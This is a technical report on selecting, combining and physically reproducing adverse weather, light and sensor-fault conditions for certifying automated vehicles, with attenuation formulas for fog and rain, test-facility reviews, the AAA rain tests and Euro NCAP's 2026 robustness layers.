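The draft lets the manufacturer choose these limits. The published standard, ISO's *Specification for operational design domain* (2023), does not cover test procedures or requirements for monitoring the attributes. It gives authorities a common language for describing the limits, but they need other means of checking whether a vehicle stays within them.

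### Finding what could defeat each sensor

ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), sets the goal of avoiding unreasonable risk from inadequacies in a system's specification or in the performance of its electronics. A triggering condition is a circumstance that exposes such an inadequacy and can lead to a hazard. FAME's *Triggering condition* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, gives the example of a road sign that a car's emergency braking system mistakes for a vehicle, causing the car to brake on a highway.

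According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard has developers search systematically for possible inadequacies and then identify the conditions that would trigger them. Wan (2025) notes in a master's thesis, *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, that no mature method exists for finding triggering conditions systematically. Many lists of these conditions probably still depend on who attended the workshop where they were drawn up.

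The Japanese manufacturers have a more disciplined approach, which starts from the physics of each sensor. It is closely related to ISO 34502, *Scenario based safety evaluation framework* (2022), which applies to limited-access highways and uses the same division into problems of perception, traffic and vehicle control. For each type of sensor, the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association has drawn up a matrix of causes (rows) and physical mechanisms (columns), and rated the effects as small, medium or great. This extract gives the highest rating for each cause.

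| Cause | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense fog | Great | Great | Small |
| Heavy rain in the air | Great | Great | Medium |
| Water on the sensor's cover | Great | Great | Great |
| Wet mud on the cover | Great | Great | Medium |
| Large misalignment | Great | Medium | Great |

There is therefore little value in testing a radar in a fog hall, but it is worth testing one with a film of water on its cover. The matrix also reduces the number of tests, because the association treats causes that share a mechanism as interchangeable. An even layer of water, ice, mud or wax weakens a radar signal in much the same way, so the tester may use whichever is easiest to reproduce, as long as it is at least as severe as anything in the ODD.

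This shortcut is convincing for sensor hardware but less so for the software that processes camera images. Two causes can reduce contrast by the same amount and still look different, and a neural network trained on thousands of rainy images and very few dusty ones may cope with rain and fail in dust. The association acknowledges that no single model describes how camera software extracts features, and uses classical methods as an illustration. A tester who relies on substitution should check it with a few runs using the omitted cause. Substitution also has to work for every sensor on the vehicle. Water is a poor substitute for mud if the vehicle has a camera, because mud hides part of the image whereas water drops bend the light.

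The choice of target matters as much as the weather, because a rain test with a white van would be much easier to pass than one with a target that is hard to detect. For lidar, the association selects black cars and mirror-like surfaces, which return weak echoes, and for cameras it selects targets that match the colour of the background.

Faults belong on the same list as environmental conditions. The Japanese matrices include misalignment and damaged covers alongside rain and fog, and some causes do not fall clearly under one engineering standard. Possenti and colleagues give the example of a cracked lens that lets in moisture, which then condenses, and note that misalignment from ageing may fall under either ISO 26262 or ISO 21448. If two departments keep separate lists, each may assume that the other has covered such a case.

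### Estimating exposure

Exposure is the share of driving done in a given condition. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a dataset whose conditions were matched to real-world driving data. In it, 70% of the driving is on dry roads, 25% on wet roads and 5% on snow or ice, and 84% is by day, 9% at night and 7% at twilight. If wetness and darkness were independent, wet roads at night would make up 0.25 × 0.09 = 2.25% of driving. The true figure is probably higher in northern Europe, where winter is both darker and wetter.

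These figures are only a start, because a wet road does not mean that rain is falling, the dataset has no category for fog, and the proportions depend on where the fleet drives. For the motorway system, the authority would want rainfall records from the roads in question, weighted by traffic. It would need readings for each minute, because hourly averages hide short bursts. If 10 mm of rain falls in 15 minutes and the rest of the hour is dry, the rate during the burst is 40 mm/h, but the hourly average is 10 mm/h, which just meets the declared limit.

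The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association sets its ranges partly from weather statistics and partly from legal limits, such as the rule that roads close when visibility falls below 50 m. Legal limits are convenient, but vehicles are already driving in the fog by the time someone notices it and closes the road.

Weather records don't cover faults, and the best data on those are probably in repair and warranty files. How long a fault lasts matters as well as how often it occurs. If one car in 1,000 has its lidar knocked out of alignment each year and drives for six months before anyone corrects it, the fault affects 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.05% of driving, or five hours in 10,000. Complete camera failure might be just as common but last only a few seconds each time, if the vehicle detects it and stops.

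### Ranking by exposure and consequence

Ranking conditions by exposure alone would put drizzle near the top and dense fog near the bottom. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) warns that rare, severe events can matter as much for safety as frequent, milder ones. A simple estimate multiplies exposure by the rate of dangerous errors and by the harm each would cause. Suppose that in 10,000 hours of driving a vehicle spends 800 hours in drizzle and 10 in dense fog, and that it dangerously misses an object once per 10,000 hours in drizzle and once per 50 hours in fog. The expected number of dangerous misses is

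drizzle: 800 × 1/10,000 = 0.08
fog: 10 × 1/50 = 0.20

If every miss does equal harm, fog contributes two and a half times as much risk as drizzle, although it is 80 times rarer. The Japanese association left out lidar ghosts caused by reflections inside the sensor because they occur infrequently. The fog comparison is a reason to question that decision, because even a rare ghost could be dangerous if it makes a car brake hard on a motorway.

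Nobody knows the error rates before testing, but published experiments help a little. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tested five image-recognition models on stop signs, mostly in simulation, with some real recordings as a check. Poor light from fog and low sun affected the models most, and performance dropped further when bad weather coincided with a partly hidden sign. This supports giving low sun a high rank, although a list based on rainfall data would omit it. But the models used only camera images and were trained on general photographs. Fog would probably rank lower for detecting cars if the vehicle also had good radar.

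Weather can also raise the consequence of a late detection. Vassilev and colleagues calculate the stopping distance as

distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction coefficient. At 48 km/h with a reaction time of one second, a car needs about 26 m on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 m on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). Their wet value is pessimistic, and f = 0.5 would give 32 m. Still, rain has a double effect, because the vehicle needs to see farther just when its sensors see less far.

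The ranking also depends on what the vehicle is doing. *When and How Severely* (2026) found that a single limit on sensor noise was stricter than necessary in four of the six driving scenarios it covers. It recommends looking at the rate of severe errors as well as the average error, since two kinds of disturbance can produce the same average but very different numbers of severe errors. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes a profile for each of 21 driving behaviours that lists the ODD parameters that stress that behaviour most. For example, worn lane markings under a film of water are likely to matter more for lane keeping than for following the car ahead.

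In practice, three or four broad classes of exposure and consequence are enough to rank conditions. Decimal scores would suggest more precision than the data have. A condition should rank higher if its error rate is very uncertain and the possible harm is large, because testing it will reveal more than testing a condition with a predictable result.

### Setting levels on both sides of the boundary

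Each selected condition needs severity levels. The ISO draft recommends testing inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it, including checking whether the system refuses to engage outside it. An April 2026 European Commission proposal for the UN guidance, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would likewise allow an authority to test inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it.

The vehicle has to drive safely inside the boundary, but at the boundary either driving on or handing over can be acceptable. With a limit of 10 mm/h, for example, no vehicle can distinguish rain of 9.9 mm/h from rain of 10.1 mm/h. At the boundary, the tester should look for unstable behaviour, such as the system disengaging and re-engaging every few seconds.

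Levels beyond the boundary matter because the vehicle may reach them before it can stop. While it recognises the change, perhaps waits for a person to take over, and brakes, it travels

x = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t the time before it brakes and a its deceleration. At 90 km/h (25 m/s), with t = 10 s and a = 4 m/s², this is 250 + 78 = 328 m. If the vehicle is driving into a storm in which the rain intensifies by 30 mm/h per kilometre, the rate rises by another 10 mm/h before it stops. The level beyond the boundary should therefore be about 20 mm/h, twice the declared limit. A vehicle that starts braking after 3 seconds would need only about 15 mm/h, which gives manufacturers a reason to improve recognition.

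Fog can thicken abruptly. A vehicle with a declared minimum visibility of 200 m can enter a bank with 50 m visibility within a few seconds, so a test at 180 m would miss the danger of such a sudden drop. According to the ISO draft, monitoring is needed to forecast an approaching boundary far enough in advance. This is feasible for a storm on a weather radar but much harder for a fog bank behind a hill.

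Rain levels also have to be based on measured rainfall. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements at the German facility CARISSMA in which settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h produced averages of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h. A test of this ODD's boundary at the nominal 10 mm/h would therefore have stayed inside it. The published rain levels at Jtown, a Japanese test site, are 30, 50 and 80 mm/h, all far beyond this ODD.

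Critics of ODD-based testing object that a manufacturer can avoid hard tests by shrinking the ODD. Shrinking it is legitimate in itself, as ISO's *Safety of the intended functionality* includes functional restrictions among the ways to reduce risk. Testing also remains difficult if the authority checks whether the vehicle recognizes the boundary. If the manufacturer lowered its limit from 10 to 2.5 mm/h, the level beyond the boundary would be about 12 mm/h at the same speed, by the calculation above, which is heavier rain than the original ODD allowed. The vehicle would not have to drive normally at that level, but it would have to notice the rain and stop safely. It would also encounter excluded rain far more often.

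The manufacturer could make recognition easy by having the vehicle stop or hand over control at the first drop of rain. This would be safe in one respect, but stops and sudden handovers on a motorway carry their own risks. In the fleet data above, a system restricted to dry roads would be unavailable for 30% of driving. The authority should therefore ask how often the vehicle is likely to leave its ODD unexpectedly, and treat frequent exits as a hazard. Some exclusions are easy to enforce, such as night driving, which a system can identify with little more than a clock and a map.

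### Combining conditions

Bad conditions often coincide, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose that the tester varies five factors for the motorway system, each at four levels:

- rain: 0, 5, 10 or 20 mm/h
- light: day, twilight, night or low sun
- dirt on the sensor covers: level 0 (clean) to 3 (heavy)
- lidar misalignment: 0 (none), 1 (0.25°), 2 (0.5°) or 3 (1°)
- target: 0 (white car), 1 (black car), 2 (motorcycle) or 3 (pedestrian)

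Five factors at four levels each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, before any repeated runs. An orthogonal array is a selection of combinations in which every level of one factor appears with every level of every other factor equally often. Such an array needs only 16 runs here. In the grid below, each cell is one run, and its three digits are the levels of dirt, misalignment and target.

| Rain | Day | Twilight | Night | Low sun |
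|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm/h | 0-0-0 | 1-2-3 | 2-3-1 | 3-1-2 |
| 5 mm/h | 1-1-1 | 0-3-2 | 3-2-0 | 2-0-3 |
| 10 mm/h | 2-2-2 | 3-0-1 | 0-1-3 | 1-3-0 |
| 20 mm/h | 3-3-3 | 2-1-0 | 1-0-2 | 0-2-1 |

Five factors with four levels each form ten pairs of factors, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, so there are 160 combinations to cover. Each run covers ten of them, and 16 runs cover all 160 exactly once. For example, if the vehicle always fails when heavy dirt coincides with a 1° misalignment, the failure will appear in the run that combines them, at 20 mm/h by day.

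The array can miss failures that need three factors, because its 16 runs cover only 160 of the 640 possible combinations of three levels, or a quarter. A black car at night appears only in dry weather (2-3-1), and a black car in rain of 10 mm/h appears only at twilight (3-0-1). The array never includes a black car at night in the rain, which is one of the first combinations an experienced tester would think of.

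This gap is wider for vehicles with several kinds of sensor. If cameras, lidar and radar can each detect an obstacle alone, the vehicle misses it only when all three fail. Darkness might stop the camera from detecting a black car, the car's wet surface and the rain might leave too weak an echo for the lidar, and water on the radar's cover might block its signal. The better the sensors back each other up, the more likely it is that the remaining dangerous failures involve three or more factors, so the less an authority should be reassured by tests that cover every pair of factors.

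Covering every combination of three takes 64 runs, and every combination of four takes 256. That is feasible in simulation but expensive on a track. A cheaper approach is to keep the 16 runs and add a few combinations from the Japanese matrices. For each sensor, the tester picks a condition that defeats it, then applies those conditions together.

A failed run also takes extra work to interpret. With five factors and only 16 runs, the results cannot separate the effect of one factor from the joint effect of two others. If the vehicle misses the motorcycle at night in 20 mm/h of rain, the tester has to repeat the run, resetting one factor at a time to its easiest level.

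Some combinations of conditions are unrealistic. *Bridging Data-Driven and Knowledge-Driven Approaches for Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2023) lists constraints between weather factors: strong wind limits the density of fog, and thick fog or cloud limits the light. A tester might exclude low sun with 20 mm/h of rain for a similar reason, although the sun can shine below the edge of a storm cloud. Deleting the run that contains this pair would also remove its nine other pairs, which appear nowhere else in the grid, so the tester would have to add runs to restore them.

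It is a mistake to test conditions only separately when they usually occur together. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association treats raindrops on the sensor's cover and rain in the air as mutually exclusive for systematic evaluation, while acknowledging that they can occur at the same time. Separating them helps to identify a cause, but on the road the same shower usually produces both, so at least one test should combine them.

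### A short list, and how to keep it honest

For the motorway system, these steps might produce the following list. The traffic situations are mostly ones the Japanese association uses for perception tests: a car cutting in, a car ahead changing lane to reveal an obstacle, a car ahead braking, and simple lane keeping.

| Condition | Place relative to the ODD | Traffic situation | Required response |
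|---|---|---|---|
| Rain 5 mm/h, night | Inside | Lane change ahead reveals a stopped black car | Avoid it |
| Low sun, wet road | Inside | Lane change ahead reveals a stopped car | Avoid it |
| Rain 10 mm/h, day | At the boundary | Grey car cuts in | Avoid it |
| Rain 10 mm/h, night | At the boundary | Person in dark clothes beside a stopped car | Avoid both |
| Rain 5 mm/h, mud over front camera | Inside, with a failure | Lane keeping | Notice and stop safely |
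| Rain 10 mm/h, night, radar off | At the boundary, with a failure | Black car ahead brakes | Avoid it, then stop safely |
| Lidar turned by 0.5°, dry | Inside, with misalignment | Car close to the lane marking | Place it in the correct lane, or notice the error and stop safely |
| Rain rising from 5 to 20 mm/h | Crossing the boundary | Stopped car in the lane ahead | Slow down, avoid the car and end the trip safely |
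| Visibility falling from 300 to 50 m | Crossing the boundary | Lane keeping | Notice and stop safely |
| Rain 20 mm/h, system off | Outside | Person tries to switch it on | Refuse |

Half the list involves darkness, a fault or both, because developers already have the most reason to test thoroughly in ordinary daylight rain. The list doesn't include snow, so in a cold country the authority should add a test in which rain turns to sleet, since the vehicle has to recognise that too.

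Publishing a list of test conditions encourages manufacturers to tune their systems to it, though some tuning is welcome. A company that improves its lidar processing because the list includes a black car has made its vehicle safer. Keeping the whole list secret would limit tuning that helps only in the test, but it would also make results hard to compare and leave manufacturers unsure what they have to achieve.

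A better solution is to test a fixed core of conditions plus extra ones that the authority draws at random. The authority publishes the factors, their ranges and the method of drawing, but draws the conditions only after the manufacturer has submitted its final software. ISO 34502, *Scenario based safety evaluation framework* (2022), offers some support for this because its annexes include constrained-random testing, in which the tester draws values at random within set limits. To keep the draw fair, every manufacturer should get the same number of conditions from each severity level.

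The number of draws determines what they can reveal. If a system fails in a share p of the possible combinations, the chance that n random draws include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails in 10% of combinations, ten random draws have a 65% chance of including a failure, and twenty have an 88% chance. If it fails in only 1%, the chance with ten draws is less than 10%. Random draws are therefore a good deterrent against tuning a system to the core list, but they are likely to miss rare weaknesses.

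For those, the authority has to rely on the manufacturer's wider evidence and on some measure of its coverage. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) distinguishes between how well the scenarios taken from driving data cover the ODD and how well they cover the details of the driving data. If the fleet rarely drove in the rain, a set of scenarios can cover the data well but still cover the ODD badly. Suitable thresholds for both measures are still an open question. The European Commission's proposal for the UN guidance would assess coverage by operating environment, driving behaviour, type of scenario and traffic rules together, because none of them is enough alone.

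## Producing and measuring fog, rain, snow and glare in physical tests

A test condition such as "rain 10 mm/h, night" is useful only if a test site can produce it and show that it did. This is easiest for fog, because one number describes most of its effect on cameras and lidar. Rain is harder, because two showers with the same intensity can affect a lidar very differently. For snow, spray and low sun, testers still depend largely on the weather.

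### What each environment does, and its unit

Water and dust in the air remove some of the light travelling between the target and the sensor, and scatter other light into the sensor. The sun and headlamps only add unwanted light. A good unit of measurement should let a second test site reproduce the first site's test.

| Environment | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Contrast falls with distance | Weak echoes, false echoes from nearby fog | Very little effect | Visibility in metres |
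| Rain | Streaks, lower contrast | Weaker echoes, stray points | Some loss, echoes from drops | mm/h, plus the size and fall speed of the drops |
| Snowfall | Flakes hide parts of the image | Many stray points | Little effect if dry | Visibility, plus mm/h of melted water |
| Spray | Hides the vehicle ahead | False objects behind that vehicle | Some loss | No common unit |
| Dust | Similar to fog | Similar to fog | Very little effect | Visibility, or mg of dust per m³ |
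| Low sun | Overexposed areas | More background noise | None | Lux at the sensor, plus the sun's height and direction |

### How fog weakens a lidar echo

The standard unit for fog is the meteorological optical range V, or visibility, which is the distance at which a dark object keeps only 5% of its contrast against the sky. Fog removes the same share of the remaining light in every metre, so contrast falls exponentially with distance. If σ is the extinction coefficient (the rate of loss per metre), then

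exp(−σV) = 0.05, so σ = ln(20)/V ≈ 3/V

At a visibility of 50 m, σ is 0.06 per metre. Light from a lidar has to pass through the fog twice, so the share that survives the trip to a target at distance R and back is

exp(−2σR) = exp(−6R/V)

For a target 50 m away in this fog, the share is exp(−6), or about 0.25%. A camera loses less light because the light travels only one way, from the target to the camera. The table gives both values for this distance.

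| Visibility | Contrast left for a camera | Light left for a lidar |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 47% | 22% |
| 100 m | 22% | 5% |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.25% |
| 20 m | 0.06% | 0.00003% |

A lidar echo also weakens with the square of the distance in clear air. If a lidar can just detect a certain target at R₀ in clear air, its range R in fog is therefore given by

R² × exp(6R/V) = R₀²

For R₀ = 150 m, the range falls to about 60 m at a visibility of 200 m and to 28 m at a visibility of 50 m. Even if a manufacturer declares a minimum visibility of 200 m, fog at that limit reduces this lidar's range by more than half.

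This calculation assumes that fog weakens the lidar's infrared light as much as visible light, which is reasonable if the droplets are much larger than the wavelength. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) gives mean droplet diameters of 2 µm for artificial radiation fog, which forms over cooling ground, and 6 µm for advection fog, which forms when moist air moves over a cold surface. Droplets of 2 µm are only slightly larger than a lidar's wavelength, so the assumption is doubtful for radiation fog. Testers can avoid the assumption by measuring the loss at the lidar's own wavelength. The formula also leaves out light that the fog reflects back into the sensor, so the real range may be shorter than calculated.

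### Fog chambers

A fog chamber is a closed hall filled with fine water droplets. The best-documented one, in Clermont-Ferrand, belongs to the French public agency Cerema and is 30 m long, 5.5 m wide and 2 m high. According to *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019), it was probably the only chamber in Europe at the time that could hold fog at a stable visibility with a choice of two droplet distributions.

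The main instrument is a transmissometer, which sends a beam of light over a known distance L and measures the share T that arrives. The visibility follows from the formula above:

V = 3L / (−ln T)

*What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020) reports that Cerema's instrument measures visibilities from 5 to 1,000 m every second. Another instrument counts droplets between 0.4 and 40 µm once a minute. Thin fog is harder to measure than thick fog. With a 10 m beam, overestimating the transmittance T by 0.01 makes a visibility of 50 m read as 52 m, but one of 200 m read as 217 m.

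The lidar benchmark used a static scene in this chamber, with targets that included dummies of a man, a woman and a child, a car, a traffic sign, a loose tyre and an old exhaust pipe. The camera benchmark compared a standard camera with a gated one, which sends out light pulses and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance returns. It grouped the results into visibility ranges of 10–20 m, 20–30 m, 30–40 m and 50–60 m. These ranges are too wide for lidar, because a target 15 m away returns 90 times as much light to the sensor at 20 m visibility as at 10 m. The chamber measures visibility continuously, so testers should attach the actual reading to each image or scan.

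The chamber's length is a bigger problem. A car at 50 km/h crosses its 30 m in 2.2 seconds, so the chamber is suited to testing sensors and slow manoeuvres. It is also too short for thin fog to have much effect. At a visibility of 200 m, 41% of a lidar's light would remain after travelling to the far wall and back.

Testers can partly compensate for a short test distance by making the fog thicker. Fog with 25 m visibility removes the same share of light over 25 m as fog with 50 m visibility does over 50 m. But the lidar echo from a target at 25 m is four times as strong because of the shorter distance, and a pedestrian appears twice as tall in the camera image. The scaled test is therefore too easy, so a failure is more informative than a pass, which is weak evidence that the system would work at the full distance.

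The German test centre CARISSMA has a larger hall. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024) describes a fog area of 1,260 m², where visibility can be reduced to 6 m. The researchers tested at visibilities of 6 m and 20 m, turning the test vehicle on the spot to see how the angle affected detection of a pedestrian dummy. Both fogs are far denser than the limits a manufacturer is likely to declare. Such tests help to find where a sensor stops detecting reliably, but an authority checking a visibility limit of 50 or 200 m needs tests near that limit, over realistic distances.

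### Why millimetres per hour are not enough

Rainfall intensity is the depth of water that collects on flat ground in an hour. It suits farmers and drainage engineers, but a lidar responds to the number and size of drops in the air at one moment. Suppose that all drops have the diameter D and fall at speed v. A large drop removes light over about twice its cross-section, which gives an extinction coefficient of

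σ = 3r / (D × v)

where r is the rainfall rate in metres per second. At 10 mm/h, r is 2.78 × 10⁻⁶ m/s. Natural drops of 2 mm fall at about 6.5 m/s, and drops of 0.5 mm at about 2 m/s. For a target 100 m away, 88% of a lidar's light survives the round trip through the large drops, but only 19% survives the trip through the small ones. A rain gauge would show 10 mm/h in both cases.

Natural rain contains a mixture of drop sizes, so the real differences are smaller. But the formula shows that artificial rain can weaken the lidar signal too much for its nominal intensity if the nozzles make the drops too small. The same happens if the drops fall too slowly, because more of them are in the air at once. Unless the nozzle pushes it downward, a drop in a hall 2 m high reaches at most 5 m/s by the time it passes a sensor mounted at 0.75 m.

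The tester therefore needs a disdrometer as well as a rain gauge. In the common laser type, each drop blocks some of the light as it falls through a thin sheet of laser light. The amount of light blocked indicates the drop's diameter, and how long the light is blocked indicates its speed.

### Rain rigs

Most rain rigs are rows of nozzles above a lane. CARISSMA's indoor rig covers 50 by 4 m. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) used it to compare a camera, a lidar and a radar at 16 to 98 mm/h. The Japan Automobile Research Institute's Jtown site has rain, fog, sunlight and street-lighting equipment in one area. A disaster research institute in Tsukuba, also in Japan, operates a much larger rain simulator. *Probabilistic Rainfall Estimation from Automotive Lidar* (2021) gives its range as 15 to 300 mm/h. Researchers there recorded lidar data from a parked car for ten minutes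 each at 15, 30 and 50 mm/h, and also from a moving car.

These facilities were built for heavy rain, and their lowest settings are often too high for a certification test. The motorway system in the earlier example has a limit of 10 mm/h, below the minimum at Tsukuba and in CARISSMA's hall. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* describes even 16 mm/h as heavy rain. Manufacturers are likely to set many of their limits at moderate rain rates, so test sites need better control at low rates.

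If the rain covers only 50 m of the path to a target 100 m away, the light passes through half as much rain as it would on the road. ROADVIEW's *Test Sites*, from a European research project on driving in bad weather, lists targets at 27, 55, 82 and 109 m on CARISSMA's outdoor ground, a more useful range of distances for testing a motorway system. A rain area 4 m wide is barely wider than one lane, so a car cutting in from the side would start the test in the dry.

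Testers also have to decide how to treat radar echoes from rain. The CARISSMA pedestrian study counted only recurring radar detections, so that these echoes would not inflate the number of detections on the dummy. This is sensible when measuring how well a radar detects a pedestrian, but in a certification test, testers should count the false detections separately because a vehicle might brake for them.

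### The equivalent-rainfall study

Xia and colleagues propose a way to express artificial rain as an equivalent amount of natural rain. They start from the fact that a gauge at one point cannot measure the rain a vehicle's sensors encounter along its path through the rain field.

A disdrometer measured the rain from a group of three nozzles in a single-lane facility. It recorded the intensity at 45 points in a 2.4 by 7.2 m area and sorted the drops at each point into a grid of 32 sizes by 32 speeds. The measurements were compared with more than 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain, collected over a year in Zhengzhou, China, with intensities up to 20 mm/h. The RainSense dataset added 728 recordings from vehicle sensors in natural rain.

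The method has four steps:

1. At each point, software finds natural samples of nearly the same intensity and averages their grids.
2. It compares this average with the artificial rain, using a measure of similarity designed for images, and lowers the score for combinations of size and speed that never occur in the natural samples. A higher score means more realistic drops.
3. It averages the intensities along a path, giving more weight to realistic points. This is the path's equivalent rainfall.
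4. It calculates an uncertainty from the variation along the path. The uncertainty grows if the drops are unrealistic, or if a lidar aimed at a dummy 20 m away gets a number of points or a brightness outside the range for natural rain.

For example, suppose a path has two points, one with 10 mm/h of rain and a realism score of 0.6, and the other with 20 mm/h and a score of 0.2. The plain average is 15 mm/h, but the equivalent rainfall is (0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 20) / 0.8 = 12.5 mm/h.

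All the results below come from one setting of the rig, which the operators call "drizzle". Paths I to V run from one side of the lane to the other, and path VI lies between IV and V.

| Path | Average intensity (mm/h) | Equivalent rainfall (mm/h) | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.0 | 8.4 ± 0.95 | 0.49 |
| II | 15.8 | 13.2 ± 1.75 | 0.23 |
| III | 15.2 | 13.0 ± 1.55 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.3 | 11.5 ± 0.31 | 0.43 |
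| V | 6.4 | 5.5 ± 0.87 | 0.69 |
| VI | 8.9 | 8.3 ± 0.34 | 0.46 |

The average intensity varies by a factor of 2.5 under the same nozzles. Moving about half a metre sideways, from path IV to path V, reduces it by 43%. Even the driest path gets far more than the 2.5 mm/h that the ISO draft gives as the limit of light rain, so "drizzle" describes none of them well. The study doesn't give the setting in mm/h, so there is no way to calculate the error as a percentage.

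The study recommends paths IV and VI, where the rain is fairly steady and moderately realistic, and lidar readings are close to those in natural rain. The wettest paths, II and III, have the least realistic drops. Path V has the most realistic drops, but the lidar received more points from the dummy there than it would in natural rain. The artificial rain generally contained too many small, slow drops.

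The measurements are convincing and show that a test report should not rely on the rig's setting. The equivalent value is harder to accept. Giving less weight to unrealistic points makes sense for judging which natural shower the path resembles, but the drops at those points still block the lidar's light. In the formula above, small, slow drops block more light than large, fast ones at the same rain intensity, so giving them less weight could make the test seem milder than it was. The stated uncertainty also depends on correction factors that the researchers chose, so it is not a statistical confidence interval.

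The evidence also comes from only one facility, one setting, one type of lidar and one target distance. The paths might rank differently for a camera, because cameras are sensitive to streaks and background brightness. The natural rain samples stop at 20 mm/h, so the method is not yet much use for assessing the heavy rain that most rigs produce.

A simpler procedure would probably be enough for certification. Before the test, the site would choose a path where the rain is steady, measure the rain's intensity and drop sizes along it, and publish both. It would then compare a reference lidar's readings on that path with its readings in natural rain.

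### Snow, spray, dust and low sun

Snow is harder to specify than rain. The melted-water rate in mm/h is a poor measure because flakes fall slowly, at around 1 m/s, and are much larger than drops of the same mass. Visibility is a more useful measure for cameras and lidar. Artificial snow usually consists of small frozen droplets rather than flakes, so it can test whether a sensor gets covered but is less suitable for testing how falling snow affects the image.

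Testers therefore often travel to snowy places. *ROADVIEW Advances Automated Driving in Rain, Fog and Snow*, from the European automated-mobility partnership CCAM, describes a dataset of more than 22,000 recordings from snowy places in Finland. Natural weather is realistic but difficult to measure. TechWorks' *Weather measurements for the winter test campaign* (2026), about a British project, reports that conditions can vary widely over a short period, even on a small site. Readings from a weather station beside the track may not match conditions between the car and the target, so instruments should be as close to that path as possible.

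Spray has no accepted unit, but the tester can specify the conditions that produce it: the depth of water on the road, the type and speed of the vehicle ahead, and the distance to it. A lorry driving along a flooded lane is probably the most realistic source. Spray should be tested separately from rain because it continues after the rain stops. If a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) limits only rainfall, the vehicle could be within its ODD at 0 mm/h and still detect almost nothing while following a lorry.

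Testers can use the same visibility formula for dust as for fog, but dark dust absorbs light as well as scattering it, so two clouds with the same visibility can look different to a camera. Testers should record both the type of dust and its concentration.

The sun's position is predictable, but the sun is low enough for a glare test only briefly. At a latitude of 50° in spring or autumn, it takes about half an hour to climb from 5° to 10° above the horizon. A team that needs a low sun straight ahead gets one such period in the morning and another in the evening, if there are no clouds and the track points the right way. A lamp can be used at any time, but as the vehicle drives from 50 m to 25 m away from it, the light becomes four times as strong and moves higher in the image, which doesn't happen with the sun. A lamp is a good substitute when the vehicle is standing still or the lamp moves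 with it.

### AAA's rain tests

Measuring a sensor in a rain rig does not show how a whole car will behave. In 2021 the American motoring association AAA tested complete cars of four popular models. Its report, *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), opens with the complaint that most public tests of driver assistance use ideal weather, light and sensors.

AAA did not use a rain field. As Maile and Simmons (2021), in *Don't rely on safety systems in cars during bad weather*, report for ABC News, the car carried a water tank and a nozzle that sprayed the whole windscreen. In the emergency braking test, each car drove toward a stopped vehicle. DBusiness' *AAA research shows ADAS brakes and lane assistance impaired in heavy rain* gives these results:

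| Test in simulated rain | Result |
|---|---|
| Emergency braking from 25 mph (40 km/h) | Collision in 17% of runs |
| Emergency braking from 35 mph (56 km/h) | Collision in 33% of runs |
| Lane keeping | Car left its lane in 69% of runs |

AAA also stamped a mixture of insects, dirt and water onto the windscreens, which had no effect on overall performance.

The rig was cheap and moved with the car, so every run had water on the windscreen all the way to the target. A car at 56 km/h, by comparison, crosses a 50 m rain field in about three seconds. But the rig mainly reproduced the water in front of the camera and did not fill the distance between the car and the target with drops. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the water also did not reach the road or the tyres.

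The collision figures could therefore be too low, because a car needs a longer distance to stop on a wet road. They could also be too high if the nozzle put more water on the glass than the simulated rain would. Lane keeping failed in most runs even without the reflections that make painted lines hard to see on a wet road. These car models are now at least five years old, and their results are weak evidence about current cars or about an automated driving system (ADS) with lidar. The method is still useful as a quick check on whether water on the windscreen is enough by itself to make a vehicle fail.

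### Weather and light in Euro NCAP's 2026 protocols

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe star ratings for safety, has since introduced points for robustness. It tests driver assistance rather than ADS and cannot stop a car from going on sale. But manufacturers care about its ratings, and its track procedures are among the most detailed available.

Those procedures exclude bad weather. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) requires a dry track, no rain or snow, visibility of more than 1 km and, for daytime tests, more than 2,000 lux of natural light. The car may not drive toward or away from direct sun. Darkness is the main adverse condition included, as many pedestrian tests take place both by day and by night.

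The organisation now adds thirteen variations, called "robustness layers", to its standard tests. Five concern the driver's input and the target's movement, for example a pedestrian who walks slightly faster. Laboratories test these on the track, choosing one at random for each scenario. The other eight concern perception and include darkness, headlamp glare, low sun, roadside objects, and a single layer for adverse weather, which combines rain, fog, and dirt, ice or moisture.

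The weather and low-sun layers have no track test. Instead, the manufacturer supplies evidence from its own driving, using Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026). For each type of road user, it must provide at least three video clips of 3 to 5 seconds that show the system classifying that road user correctly. The template has fields for the share of the manufacturer's driving done on dry, wet and snowy roads, but none for rainfall in mm/h or visibility in fog. It also covers detection rates but sets no minimum for them, and the manufacturer may leave out figures it considers commercially sensitive.

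This is weak evidence, because three clips of pedestrians in light rain would apparently fill the weather row even if the system fails in fog, and a manufacturer can choose its best clips from thousands of hours. The rules also allow some loss of performance as long as the function remains available, which is reasonable for driver assistance but too lenient for a vehicle without a supervising driver.

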